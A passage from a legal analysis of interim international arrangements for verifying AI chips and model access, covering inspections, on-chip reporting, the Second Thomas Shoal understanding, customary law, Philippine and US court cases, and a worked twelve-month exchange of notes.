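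Reciprocity also helps, because if the exporting state registers some of its own chips on the same form, its lawyers will find it hard to argue that filling it in implies submission. Full reciprocity may be unrealistic when one side has far more chips, but even registering one data centre on each side would support the host's argument.

#### On-site inspection

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, unlike most of the technical methods they review. The cameras need more legal care than the visits because they keep recording after the inspectors leave. The host could own the cameras and supply the footage, and both governments could put seals on the cameras to reveal any tampering.

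Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff, since inconsistent answers may reveal a violation. Compelling someone to answer exercises enforcement jurisdiction, so an arrangement should make interviews voluntary or have the host's officials summon staff under local law. A team from a third country could carry out both the counts and the interviews, if the two governments can find one they trust with commercial secrets.

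#### On-chip reporting

A chip, or a small processor next to it, can exchange signals with servers in several countries. The time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. The method can reveal only a general location, which some hosts would prefer to a visit. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the chip's private key could fake the result.

Who operates the servers matters legally, because if the exporting state's export control agency runs them, a foreign regulator is continuously collecting data from the host's territory. A body appointed by both governments could run the servers instead and report only chips that appear to have moved.

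The same hardware could control chips as well as report on them. Three of the eight proposals include firmware-based licensing, under which a chip needs a digital authorisation to work, and four include kill switches. An exporting state that could turn off chips in a foreign data centre would have practical enforcement power there without sending anyone. The host could reserve its legal position, but it would have trouble describing such a switch as an exchange of information.

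Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Finke mentions a reciprocal design in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. This would treat the parties equally, but each would give the others control over its domestic chips. For a short arrangement, a device outside the chip seems easier to accept. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with what the operator has declared. Both sides could vet the taps. Some versions would work with existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware, and the method still has unsolved technical problems.

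#### Training limits

A training limit caps the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model. The parties can write it as a mutual promise: "Neither party will carry out or allow a training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its territory." This promise needs no licensing authority, and each government can enforce it under its own law.

A rule that requires approval for smaller runs is harder to reconcile with a reservation, because somebody has to grant the approval. If the parties need such a rule, a committee in which both have an equal vote is safer than either side's regulator. A verifier could check whether developers have declared their runs honestly by repeating parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. A neutral operator would be most useful here, but Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". They also suggest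 restricting the data flow between groups of chips, so that the chips can still answer users' queries but cannot train a large model together. Inspectors could check this restriction without reading any code.

#### Evaluation access

A government may want to test a foreign model for dangerous abilities without receiving a copy of it. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. It would run only code that both sides had approved and would hide the sensitive data from both. They doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

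The larger jurisdictional risk arises after the test. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that, before deploying a model widely, a developer must address any unmanageable risk of the model helping people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Someone has to decide which risks are unmanageable. If the testing state's agency decides, it is in effect licensing a foreign model. If the agency sends its results to the developer's home government, which then decides under its own law, the testing state gains information and influence but no veto.

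### Whether a dispute clause accepts jurisdiction

A state that agrees to a dispute clause accepts the authority of whoever will decide the dispute. If a host agrees to arbitration, it accepts that the arbitrators can rule on the questions it sends them. This does not imply that the exporting state can regulate the host's data centres. The host would concede much more by agreeing to send disputes to the exporting state's courts or licensing agency, or to let that state's law govern the arrangement.

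Under article XI of the Antarctic Treaty, the parties to a dispute first consult each other, and the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if all of them consent in that case. This protects a reservation well but can leave a dispute unresolved indefinitely. The parties to a compute arrangement could consult each other but have an independent expert make binding decisions on technical questions, such as whether a room contained 9,700 chips or 10,000.

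The clause should expressly bar the expert from deciding the larger legal question, for example: "The expert may decide only the number, type and location of the chips, and may not decide whose law governs them."

### The understanding on Second Thomas Shoal

Careful wording may achieve little if outsiders cannot read it. In 1999 the Philippines ran a navy ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, aground on Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and has kept troops on board since. China claims sovereignty over the shoal, but an arbitral tribunal found in 2016 that it lies within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. After a violent confrontation in June 2024, the two governments reached an understanding on supply missions to the ship. Sources told GMA News Online that the governments did this by exchanging diplomatic notes. The text is not known to be public.

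#### Two accounts of the same text

In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Reaching Provisional Arrangement with the Philippines* (2024), the spokesperson first asserted sovereignty, then said China was "willing to allow" deliveries of living necessities if the Philippines gave advance notice and the deliveries underwent on-site verification. The Philippine foreign ministry called the part about notice and verification "inaccurate" and added that both sides clearly understood that the arrangement would not prejudice their national positions, according to the Philippine News Agency's *DFA refutes Chinese claim on ‘prior notification’ in Ayungin deal*.

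After the first mission, on 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China’s Handling of Philippine Resupply* (2024) said that China had been informed beforehand, had confirmed the cargo at the scene and had "let the vessel through". The Philippines objected the next day. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *DFA Spokesperson's Response to MFA Spokesperson's Statement* (2024) referred to an "explicit agreement" that the understanding would not prejudice national positions.

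Foreign Secretary Enrique Manalo soon gave a fuller answer, as Rocamora reported in *Manalo on Ayungin deal* (2024). Manalo preferred "exchange of information" to "notification" and said China had to provide information too. Asked whether China could refuse a mission, he replied that a refusal was "not part of the understanding". Both points are good defences, because a reciprocal duty implies no hierarchy and a notice the recipient cannot reject is not a request for permission.

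#### From "informed" to "approved"

In September 2024 China's coast guard said a mission took place "in accordance with the provisional agreement", the Taipei Times (2024) reported. By November the coast guard was saying that a delivery had gone ahead "with China's approval", according to the Global Times' *Philippine civilian vessel delivers supplies to illegally grounded warship on Ren'ai Jiao* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry was still using weaker wording in April 2025, when its spokesperson said that China "had been informed", according to Ma (2025), in *Seven rounds of Philippine resupply missions conducted with prior notification*.

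The dispute worsened in July 2026, when a confrontation at the shoal wounded two Philippine navy personnel. China said the understanding barred repairs to the ship and accused the Philippines of violating it, according to the Daily Tribune's *DFA Challenges Carpio on China RORE Deal Criticism* (2026). The Philippine foreign ministry replied that the arrangement required no permission, allowed no boarding or inspection and recognised no foreign jurisdiction, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines says China shoal deal needs no permission for resupply* (2026).

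On 24 September 2026 Chinese ships closed in on a supply mission about 60 nautical miles from the shoal, and the Philippine commander suspended it to avoid an escalation (Daily Tribune, *Chinese vessels interfere with Philippine resupply mission to Ayungin Shoal*, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times said missions could proceed only with China's permission, and one said China had rejected a Philippine "request" (*China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao*, 2026). A mission on 21 October reached the ship "with approval from the Chinese side", according to China's coast guard (Xinhua, *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao*, 2026). The Philippine military answered that it needed no foreign power's clearance (Daily Tribune, *AFP*, 2026).

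China then offered a video as new evidence. *Philippines denies needing China's approval for resupply* (Fan and Shen, 2026) describes the Philippine crew answering the coast guard's questions item by item, including the weight of each supply. Fan and Shen, who write for Chinese state media, present this as proof of an inspection that the Philippines denies. The answers are also consistent with Manalo's exchange of information, since a crew can list its cargo without asking for permission. But they resemble the on-site verification that China described in 2024, and the video will probably persuade more people than a ministry's explanation of an unpublished text.

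The two autumn missions help China's argument more. The mission China opposed turned back, and the one it says it approved got through. The Philippines can reply that warships are evidence of power, not of legal authority.

#### How well the Philippine reservation has held

Antonio Carpio, a retired Philippine Supreme Court justice, wants the government to end the understanding. He warned that China could cite Philippine acquiescence as a waiver of rights under the 2016 ruling, according to the Daily Tribune's *Marcos* (2026). Such a claim by China looks weak, because the Philippines has objected quickly and often. Carpio's complaint about secrecy is more convincing, because nobody outside the two governments can check whether the text requires notice, verification or neither. The foreign ministry answered that 15 missions had taken place under the understanding without incident by August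 2026, and challenged Carpio to propose a safer alternative.

Philippine officials have also changed what they call their understanding with China. In 2024 the foreign ministry's spokesperson referred to "the agreement". In July 2026 the ministry insisted that it was a "provisional understanding", not a provisional agreement (Lee-Brago and Punongbayan, 2026, *‘Provisional understanding’ with China confirmed by DFA*). In August President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. hesitated even to use the word "arrangement", because he wanted to deny that the Philippines had given up any rights. But the two sides agreed on the protection for national positions too, so the more firmly a president denies that there is an arrangement, the harder it is to hold China to that protection.

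The governments could have published the sentence on national positions and kept the operational details secret. A joint summary of who informs whom would have helped even more. AI arrangements will often contain secrets about data centre security, so partial release may be the most negotiators can achieve.

China and the Philippines each claim rights at the shoal that exclude the other's, whereas two states may both have some authority over the same chips. Even so, "informed" could easily become "approved" with compute. An exporting state's software might mark each notified transfer as "approved", and after a year its lawyers could cite several thousand approvals.

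### Records, objections and instructions

The parties should sign a short record after each inspection, listing the date, the rooms, the chips by serial number, the people present and any disagreement about the count. It should have no box for "compliant" or "approved", and it could repeat the non-prejudice clause at the bottom. If China and the Philippines had signed such a record for each mission, showing what information each side gave and that nobody issued a permit, the video would matter much less.

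When an official on the other side describes the arrangement as acceptance of its authority, the host should reply in writing within days. The reply only needs to quote the statement, reject it and refer to the clause. A diplomatic note is better evidence than a press release that the other government received the objection. The host need not answer every commentator. In the shoal dispute, a coast guard spokesperson's claim of "approval" deserves a response, but an academic's comment in a newspaper usually doesn't.

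Agencies need a shared list of words to use and avoid. Philippine agencies have mostly used consistent language. The National Maritime Council denied that the understanding was an instrument for approving or restricting Philippine activities (Unite, *NMC*, 2026), and the foreign ministry and the armed forces took the same position. In an AI arrangement, the trade ministry, the safety institute, the embassy and the head of government's speechwriters would all need the list.

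Operators need instructions too, because their employees will meet the inspectors. An engineer asked whether a server is "within its licence" may say yes to be helpful. The host should tell operators to answer questions about serial numbers, locations and power use, and to refer questions about legal status to the ministry.

### Renewal and expiry

Finke examines how an agreement to limit AI training might end, assuming the NATO countries and China have signed it. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveys sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave.

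Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Because the parties make the final decision, no single government or outside body can declare that the others are still unsafe. An arrangement on chips should follow the same principle. If the limits last until "the exporting state is satisfied" with the host's security, the host has given that state a continuing power to decide when they end.

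The proposal is less suitable as a model for the length of an interim arrangement. Finke wants limits to last until AI development is safer, whereas a host that disputes jurisdiction wants temporary rules to end before they look permanent, so a fixed date suits the host better. Finke rates a fixed time limit highly for precedent and ease of verification, but warns that developers may spend the final months preparing to expand and that the deadline gives lobbyists something to target. A fixed date also avoids arguments about whether a state had good enough reasons to leave, such as the one over North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many states still refuse to recognise.

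The end date should not depend on one side's claim. China said in 2024 that it would allow deliveries to the Philippine warship "between now and when the warship is towed away", so by its account the interim period ends when the Philippines gives up its position. A compute arrangement that lasts "until the host adopts equivalent export controls" would have the same defect.

After the arrangement expires, on-chip software may keep sending location data and cameras may keep recording. If the host knows this and does nothing, the exporting state can argue that the reporting never depended on the arrangement. The arrangement's text should name who turns off each system, and both sides should confirm in writing that it has stopped.

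Repeated renewal makes it harder to maintain that an arrangement is interim, even with a good clause. Each year adds conduct for a lawyer to cite. Businesses also adapt, for example by signing long contracts with customers the arrangement allows, which makes the next renewal harder to refuse. And the phrase "pending a settlement" loses credibility if nobody is trying to reach one. Norway and Russia settled their Barents Sea boundary after decades of renewing their interim arrangement, but they had kept negotiating over the boundary. Governments are not holding comparable negotiations over authority to regulate chips.

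The parties could meet once a year to discuss the legal dispute and record that it remains open, even if they make no progress. They should renew by signing a new document that repeats the reservation, updates the list of disputed claims and sets another end date. Automatic renewal is more convenient, but it lets years pass without either side restating its position. To avoid a gap, they could sign at least 30 days before expiry. A limit of two renewals would force them to decide whether they still want a temporary arrangement or are ready to negotiate a permanent one.

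## Checking the effect on other states, national courts and companies

An arrangement can affect states, courts and companies that never agreed to it or to its reservation of rights, even if both governments follow it carefully. In the chip-counting example, a neighbouring state may cite the inspections as a model, a judge in the host state may ask whether the government had the power to allow them, and the data centre's operator may receive contradictory orders.

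### Other states and customary law

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Even if the host and the exporting state agree that counting chips is not evidence of jurisdiction, China can still claim authority over a Chinese model that runs on those chips. Other governments can also use the inspections as evidence of what international law generally allows.

They would do so by arguing that a rule of custom has formed. Customary international law binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* call this the "two-element" approach. Just Security's *The 2018 Annual Report of the U.N. International Law Commission* explains that, under conclusion 9, states must follow the practice with "a sense of legal right or obligation",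 which distinguishes it from "mere usage or habit". For example, almost all governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but none thinks the law requires it.

For compute, the rule would be that a state may control how people use chips abroad because the chips contain its technology. It would matter a great deal to host states, because customary law can bind a government that has never signed an agreement to it.

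#### Does compliance under a reservation count?

Suppose twenty host states admit American inspectors, and each signs a clause preserving its objections to US export law. The United States could cite twenty examples of practice, and it clearly believes it is acting within its legal rights. But a customary rule would also have to bind the hosts, so their view matters too, and the clauses are written evidence that they do not accept such a rule.

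The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected a similar inference in the *Lotus* case. France had argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas, so the law must forbid such prosecutions. The Court answered that this restraint could show a custom only if states had felt a duty to hold back. In 1969 the International Court of Justice took the same approach to seabed boundaries in the North Sea. Several states had drawn their boundaries by the same method, but the Court found no evidence that they had felt legally bound to use it.

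The opposing argument is that widespread compliance makes a claim normal, even when states have reserved their rights. After ten years, host ministries may have standard forms for helping operators get US licences, and banks may refuse to lend to a data centre without one. New officials may assume that the law requires these practices. Governments rarely explain their motives, so judges often have to infer acceptance from what states do.

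Other states may also copy the claim, and a government that regulates foreign goods because of what they contain will find it hard to object when they do. In October 2025 China announced controls on some foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, although it suspended them within weeks.

The hosts have the better legal argument, because a state that complies for fear of losing its chip supply is not acting from a sense of legal duty, however often it complies. However, they need evidence of that motive. Publicly repeating the reservation provides good evidence, but if a host complies silently for ten years, a court has to guess why. Even if a host would win in court, there may be nobody in the next negotiation who is willing to question the licence requirement.

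Custom can also form between just two states. In 1960 the International Court of Justice held that Portugal had a right to move civilians and ordinary goods across Indian territory between its enclaves, because the British and then the Indian authorities had let them through freely for more than a century. Portugal had no such right for its troops, which had crossed only with permission. This distinction supports admitting foreign inspectors by a separate invitation for each visit.

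#### Persistent objection

A state can avoid being bound by a new rule of customary international law if it objects while the rule is still forming. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, it must express the objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. In 1951, the International Court of Justice held that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing lines across bays could not in any case apply to Norway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast.

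A reservation of rights may not meet these requirements. The wording that an exporting state is most likely to accept, "this arrangement does not decide whose law applies", stops others from inferring that the host agrees, but it is not a clear objection. A clause in a confidential arrangement is weaker still, because other states do not know about it.

A host that wants to be a persistent objector should therefore send a separate diplomatic note and circulate it, for example through the United Nations. The note could read: "The Government does not accept that a chip's origin gives any state authority over its use in another state's territory. Our cooperation on inspections does not imply otherwise." The host need not repeat the objection after every shipment, but it should do so when the exporting state makes a new claim or governments debate the subject. It also has to act consistently,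 because a ministry that orders operators to obtain foreign licences "as the law requires" will weaken the objection more than a missed protest would.

The *Draft conclusions* treat persistent objection as exceptional. A state that objects does not stop the rule from binding everyone else, and its objection does not help it if the exporting state refuses to sell it chips.

### The Philippine ruling on a joint seismic survey

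A reservation that protects a government's position against another state may be useless in that government's own courts. In March 2005 the national oil companies of the Philippines, China and Vietnam agreed to look for signs of oil in 142,886 square kilometres of the South China Sea that their governments disputed. They planned to use seismic surveys, which map the rock beneath the seabed. The agreement ran for three years from July 2005.

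The companies put a reservation in the preamble saying that signing would "not undermine the basic position" of any of the three governments in the dispute. This is much narrower than the Antarctic or Argentina–UK wording, because it mentions the signing but not the surveys or the data they would produce. The Philippine Supreme Court did not have to consider that gap, because its case concerned Philippine law, but a tribunal deciding a dispute between China and the Philippines might have had to.

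#### The constitutional ground

A group of Philippine legislators challenged the agreement in May 2008, about six weeks before it expired. In January 2023 the Supreme Court of the Philippines declared it unconstitutional and void. Twelve justices supported the ruling and two dissented, according to the Court's *SC Declares Unconstitutional the Joint Marine Seismic Undertaking*.

Article XII, section 2 of the Philippine constitution requires the exploration of natural resources to be under the state's "full control and supervision". Wholly foreign-owned companies may take part in large-scale oil exploration only under an agreement for technical or financial assistance. The president must make this agreement and report it to Congress within 30 days. The head of the Philippine oil company, not the president, signed the survey agreement. The agreement also didn't provide for any assistance, since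 the three companies split the survey costs equally.

The government argued that the survey was only a "pre-exploration activity", as the agreement called it. Gaerlan (2023), writing for the majority in *Bayan Muna Party-List Representatives Satur C. Ocampo and Teodoro A. Casiño*, looked at the survey's purpose instead. The companies wanted to know whether the area contained petroleum, so they were exploring for it, whether or not they meant to extract any. If national law regulates inspections, a judge could likewise apply it to a data centre inspection that the government calls a "technical visit".

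The Court also objected to the companies' joint ownership of the survey data. Even after the confidentiality period ended, the Philippine company needed the Chinese and Vietnamese companies' written consent to sell or disclose the data. Gaerlan held that information about whether oil exists is part of exploration, so the state had unlawfully given up control over it. The closest parallel in an AI arrangement is a jointly owned chip register or set of test results. A host should check whether its law allows it to share ownership of such records or give another government a veto over their release.

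#### Why the reservation did not help

The government cited the reservation as proof that the Philippines had kept its rights over the islands, waters and resources. That would have been a good answer if China or Vietnam had claimed otherwise, but the Court was deciding whether Philippine officials had followed the Philippine constitution. Officials cannot exempt themselves from the constitution by agreeing on a preamble with foreign companies.

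The reservation even helped the legislators. The government asked the Court to reconsider, arguing that nobody had established exactly where the survey area was. The Court refused in June 2023. Gaerlan pointed out that the government had relied on the reservation, and on the country's "full ownership" of resources in the area, and had therefore agreed that the Philippines claimed the area. The constitution applied because of the claim that the reservation protected. Similarly, a host that insists only its law governs a data centre gives its own judges grounds to apply that law to the inspections.

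The government had also changed its description of the agreement, first calling it a purely corporate act in which the president had no part, then asking the Court to treat it as foreign policy and defer to the president. The Court found this ironic. Signing through a company can help a government avoid recognising another government's claim, but the company may lack the power to sign, much as the European Commission lacked the power to act alone in *Spain v Commission*.

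#### The dissents and the comparison with AI

Justice Amy Lazaro-Javier argued in dissent that the case was mainly about foreign relations, and that the Court should have read "exploration" narrowly to leave the government room to manage a dangerous dispute. She also objected that the Court had no certified copy of the confidential agreement and was relying partly on a map from an online news article. Both dissenters thought the Court should not rule on an agreement that had expired in 2008.

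The majority replied that it could rule because the alleged violation was grave, the public interest was high, the meaning of "exploration" needed settling and the government might make a similar agreement again. Lazaro-Javier wanted evidence that another such agreement was reasonably likely, not just possible. The majority's concern about a repeat was fair, since the Philippines had signed a memorandum with China on oil and gas cooperation in 2018. Lazaro-Javier was right that judges are poorly placed to weigh diplomatic harm, but the Court did not need to weigh it to see that the president had not signed the original agreement.

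The comparison with AI is limited because few constitutions have special rules about chips. But many require parliament to approve certain agreements, and ordinary laws on privacy or trade secrets may restrict what foreign inspectors can see. Courts can also still review a short-term agreement, as happened in the Philippines more than 14 years after the government's agreement ended.

A domestic court ruling against an arrangement may not release the government from its treaty obligations. Under article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that broke its own rules on who may conclude treaties can escape the treaty on that ground only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A host state could therefore be bound by treaty to admit inspectors while its own court forbids it to do so. Before it signs, its lawyers need to establish who must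 sign, whether parliament must approve and what the inspectors may lawfully take away.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models led to a lawsuit that might have tested US authority over model access. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, has developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off. On 23 June Legion sued the government in the federal court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

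MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion alleged the order went beyond three statutes: the Export Control Reform Act; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers in emergencies; and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued.

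The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

Legion dropped its case early enough that it could normally file it again, but it would probably need a new order to challenge. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked who could say the government would not do the same to "another company, like OpenAI", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. His worry is reasonable, but when American courts hear a case because the problem may recur, they usually ask whether it is likely to affect the same plaintiff. This is close to the test Lazaro-Javier wanted in the Philippines.

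#### How strong the claims were

Legion's case would have been difficult even if the order had stayed in place. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. That leaves the argument that the department acted *ultra vires*, or outside the powers Congress gave it, which American courts accept only when an agency has plainly broken a clear statutory limit.

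FedEx argued unsuccessfully that it should not be liable for packages whose contents it could not realistically check. In 2018 it paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it had shipped restricted items to France and Pakistan without licences. A year later it sued the US Department of Commerce, asking the court to declare the export rules "unlawful as applied" to it (*FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al*, D.D.C. 2020). The federal trial court in Washington dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

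Legion's better argument was that the order was hard to reconcile with the department's own advice on cloud computing since 2009. But a court could have found that access to a powerful model raised different questions, or that a change of advice was not a plain breach of the statute.

#### What a court would make of earlier compliance

Anthropic's compliance would not have shown that the order was lawful, because a company cannot give an agency powers that Congress withheld. Similarly, FedEx could still challenge the rules after settling under them.

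Anthropic's compliance could still have made it less clear who caused Legion's loss. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had disabled the models for everyone, so the government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost access because of Anthropic's decision. Legion anticipated this argument in its complaint, alleging that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied "under threat of enforcement consequences". This reply was strong for the developers in Canada, whom the order covered directly, but weaker for the staff in California.

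A foreign government's cooperation would matter less directly. American judges try to read ambiguous statutes consistently with international law. The Export Control Reform Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", so an operator abroad could argue that the phrase reaches only as far as international law allows. US government lawyers might answer that other states had helped to enforce the same controls for years. A host that had publicly reserved its position could send the court a brief explaining that it had cooperated without accepting US authority. A judge might still decide that Congress had intended the wider reach, and the statute would then prevail in an American court.

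### Companies between two governments

A reservation between states gives a company no immunity from either state's law. Suppose the arrangement allows an operator to move 500 chips to another building after notifying the exporting state. The operator gives notice and moves the chips, and the exporting state prosecutes it for moving them without a licence. The operator cannot use the non-prejudice clause as a defence, because the clause preserved both governments' positions, including the exporting state's position that the operator needed a licence.

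The operator needs a legally effective rule to protect it, and each government has to put that rule into its own law. The exporting state could issue a general licence covering all transfers the arrangement allows. The host state might need to pass an exemption from its privacy or secrecy laws so that the operator can lawfully show customer records to foreign inspectors. If the two governments cannot make these changes before inspections start, they should tell operators which risks remain.

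#### When the orders conflict

Some governments forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. Since 1996 the EU has prohibited European companies from complying with listed US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. China's commerce ministry has been able since 2021 to prohibit compliance with foreign measures it considers unjustified. The EU's list does not include the US controls on AI chips, but a host state could adopt a similar law that covered them.

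The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this kind of conflict in 2021, after a German telecoms company ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. The Court held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey a listed US law, the company has to prove that it had another reason. The German courts also had to consider whether forcing the company to continue the contracts would cause it disproportionate losses. The ruling gives companies some relief, but a data centre operator in the same position could still be penalised in one country for doing what another requires.

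A contract cannot remove that risk, but the operator and its customers can agree in advance on what happens if the orders conflict.

| Issue | Possible contract wording | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws apply | "Each party will obey the laws that bind it. This contract does not decide which laws those are." | A supplier may insist that the customer promise to obey its home state's export law |
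| Conflicting orders | "The operator may suspend the affected service while it seeks a licence or exemption." | The customer loses the service, and the suspension may itself break a blocking law |
| Notice | "The operator will send the customer the order within 24 hours, unless the law forbids it." | A government may require secrecy |
| Losses | "The operator will refund unused fees, but owes no damages for obeying a binding order." | The customer bears its own business losses, and the parties may dispute whether the order was binding |

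The suspension clause should cover only the users or chips that the order names. This works only if the operator can quickly separate them from the rest, which Anthropic could not do in June. Collecting every user's nationality in advance would solve that problem but create a privacy problem, so a customer may prefer to give the operator a list of affected staff only when an order arrives.

Contract rights are also of limited use against a government. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which helped explain how the order had harmed it. But Legion could not use that right to make the Commerce Department let Anthropic perform the contract, and it did not make Anthropic a party to the lawsuit.

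#### Complying under protest

A company can obey an order and still dispute it. When it complies, it should write to the regulator, for example: "We are suspending access because your letter threatens penalties. We do not accept that the regulations you cite authorise this order, and we reserve the right to challenge it." Such a letter makes it harder for the regulator to call the compliance voluntary, but it does not suspend the order or extend the deadline for a legal challenge.

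The same approach works for licence applications. A foreign operator affected by the remote-access rule could apply "to the extent that section 744.24 governs this data centre" and explain in a covering letter that it is applying to avoid an interruption. The facts in the application must still be complete and accurate, because reserving a legal position is not a defence to making false statements about customers.

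Settlements need more care because a regulator may ask the company to admit a violation or give up its right to challenge the penalty. The company should try to limit any admission or waiver to the past transactions in dispute, so that it can still contest the rule in later cases.

Companies often have reasons not to press a legal objection. Anthropic publicly criticised the June order on the day it received it, according to TechRadar. By the time Legion sued, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Thanking officials does not concede that they had legal authority. A company that needs its next licence may sensibly keep its public statements polite to stay on good terms with officials, and it can put its legal objection in a private letter.

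A company's letter reserves only the company's position. If the host state also disputes the order, it must make its own objection, and it can do so promptly only if it knows about the order. The operator's contract or local licence should therefore require the operator to tell the host's ministry about foreign orders within a day or two, where the law allows.

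## A worked example of a twelve-month arrangement

This section expands the chip-counting example into a complete text. The arrangement is invented, and its dates and figures serve only to make the disputes concrete.

State A exports AI chips and is home to a company that develops AI models. State B has a data centre with 20,000 of A's chips, which a local company, the operator, owns and rents out. A claims licensing authority over the chips even after delivery. It also claims that people abroad need its licence for remote access, whether to the chips in B or to a model on servers in A. B denies both claims.

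A's claims resemble American ones. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that advanced chips need a US licence if the recipient's parent company is headquartered in a listed country such as China, even if the recipient is elsewhere. The Vanguard USA estimates that 750 Nvidia H100s provide enough computing power for the US remote-access rule to apply. If B's chips were H100s, the data centre would have about 27 times that much.

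A wants to know that the chips are still in B. B wants its evaluators to test A's newest model before local banks and hospitals start using it. The two governments sign a binding exchange of notes and publish it, except for annexes that contain security details.

### The operative rules

An inspection can look like a licence condition even when it is not one. GAO (2008), the audit office of the US Congress, describes a programme that let trusted Chinese companies receive American semiconductor equipment without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews by US officials, so the visits were a term of US authorisation. Visits can instead rest on an agreement between governments. In 2004 the American and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on procedures for checking how Chinese buyers used controlled US goods, according to *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), a US government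 summary. But the purpose was still to enforce American export controls. B therefore wants an agreement on visits that also limits the inspectors to counting.

The rule on information follows a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Communities, *Application of Positive Comity Principles in the Enforcement of their Competition Laws*. That agreement lets one side's competition authorities ask the other's to act against anticompetitive conduct on the other's territory. An authority may use information it receives under the agreement only to carry the agreement out, unless the sender consents to another use.

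The left column contains the complete rules.

| Text | Reason |
|---|---|
| **1.** "The chips" are the 20,000 processors that Annex A lists by model and serial number. "Remote access" means using the chips or the model from outside the building that houses them. | Serial numbers identify the chips without mentioning A's law. The US rule does not define "remote access", as WilmerHale notes, so the parties need their own definition. |
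| **2.** By the fifth day of each month, B will tell A how many of the chips are in the data centre and list any that have left. | "Tell" does not invite a decision, and B need not wait for a reply. |
| **3.** B invites, and will admit, a joint team to count the chips on 15 March, 15 June, 15 September and 1 December 2027. The team will not assess compliance with any law. | "Invites" shows that access comes from B, and "will admit" stops B from cancelling. A joint team looks less like A's enforcement officers. |
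| **4.** Both parties accept that, during the term, the operator may rent remote access to the chips to any customer outside Annex C. B will prevent rentals to the companies in Annex C. | "Both parties accept" keeps "may" from reading as A's permission. A's blacklist can supply the names, but A cannot add one alone. |
| **5.** From 1 April to 30 May 2027, A will ensure that B's evaluators can send queries to the model in Annex D. The evaluators will not receive its weights or train another model on its answers. | "A will ensure" binds the government that could block the developer. "Send queries" avoids "export" and "release". The limits meet A's concern about copying. |
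| **6.** A will not penalise anyone, during the term or later, for a use of the chips that paragraph 4 allows. A will first issue any exemption that it considers necessary under its own law. B need not send a report until A has done so. | "Or later" covers prosecutions after expiry. "It considers necessary" attributes the legal view to A. The last sentence gives A a reason to act promptly. |
| **7.** Each party will use information from the other only to carry out this arrangement or to show a breach of it. | A cannot search B's reports for companies to prosecute, but can still prove that chips are missing. |
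| **8.** An expert whom both parties appoint will settle disagreements about the number, type or location of the chips. The expert may not decide whose law governs them. | A dispute about counting cannot grow into a ruling on jurisdiction. |
| **9.** This arrangement runs from 1 January to 31 December 2027. The parties may renew it only by signing a new text that repeats paragraphs 10 and 11. | Each renewal restates both sides' positions. |

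The rules give neither party a right to leave early. The 1998 competition agreement allows either side to leave on 60 days' notice, but here B will have finished its model tests by 30 May. Under the same clause, B could give notice the next day and leave by the end of July, and A would lose the last two inspections.

### The non-prejudice clause

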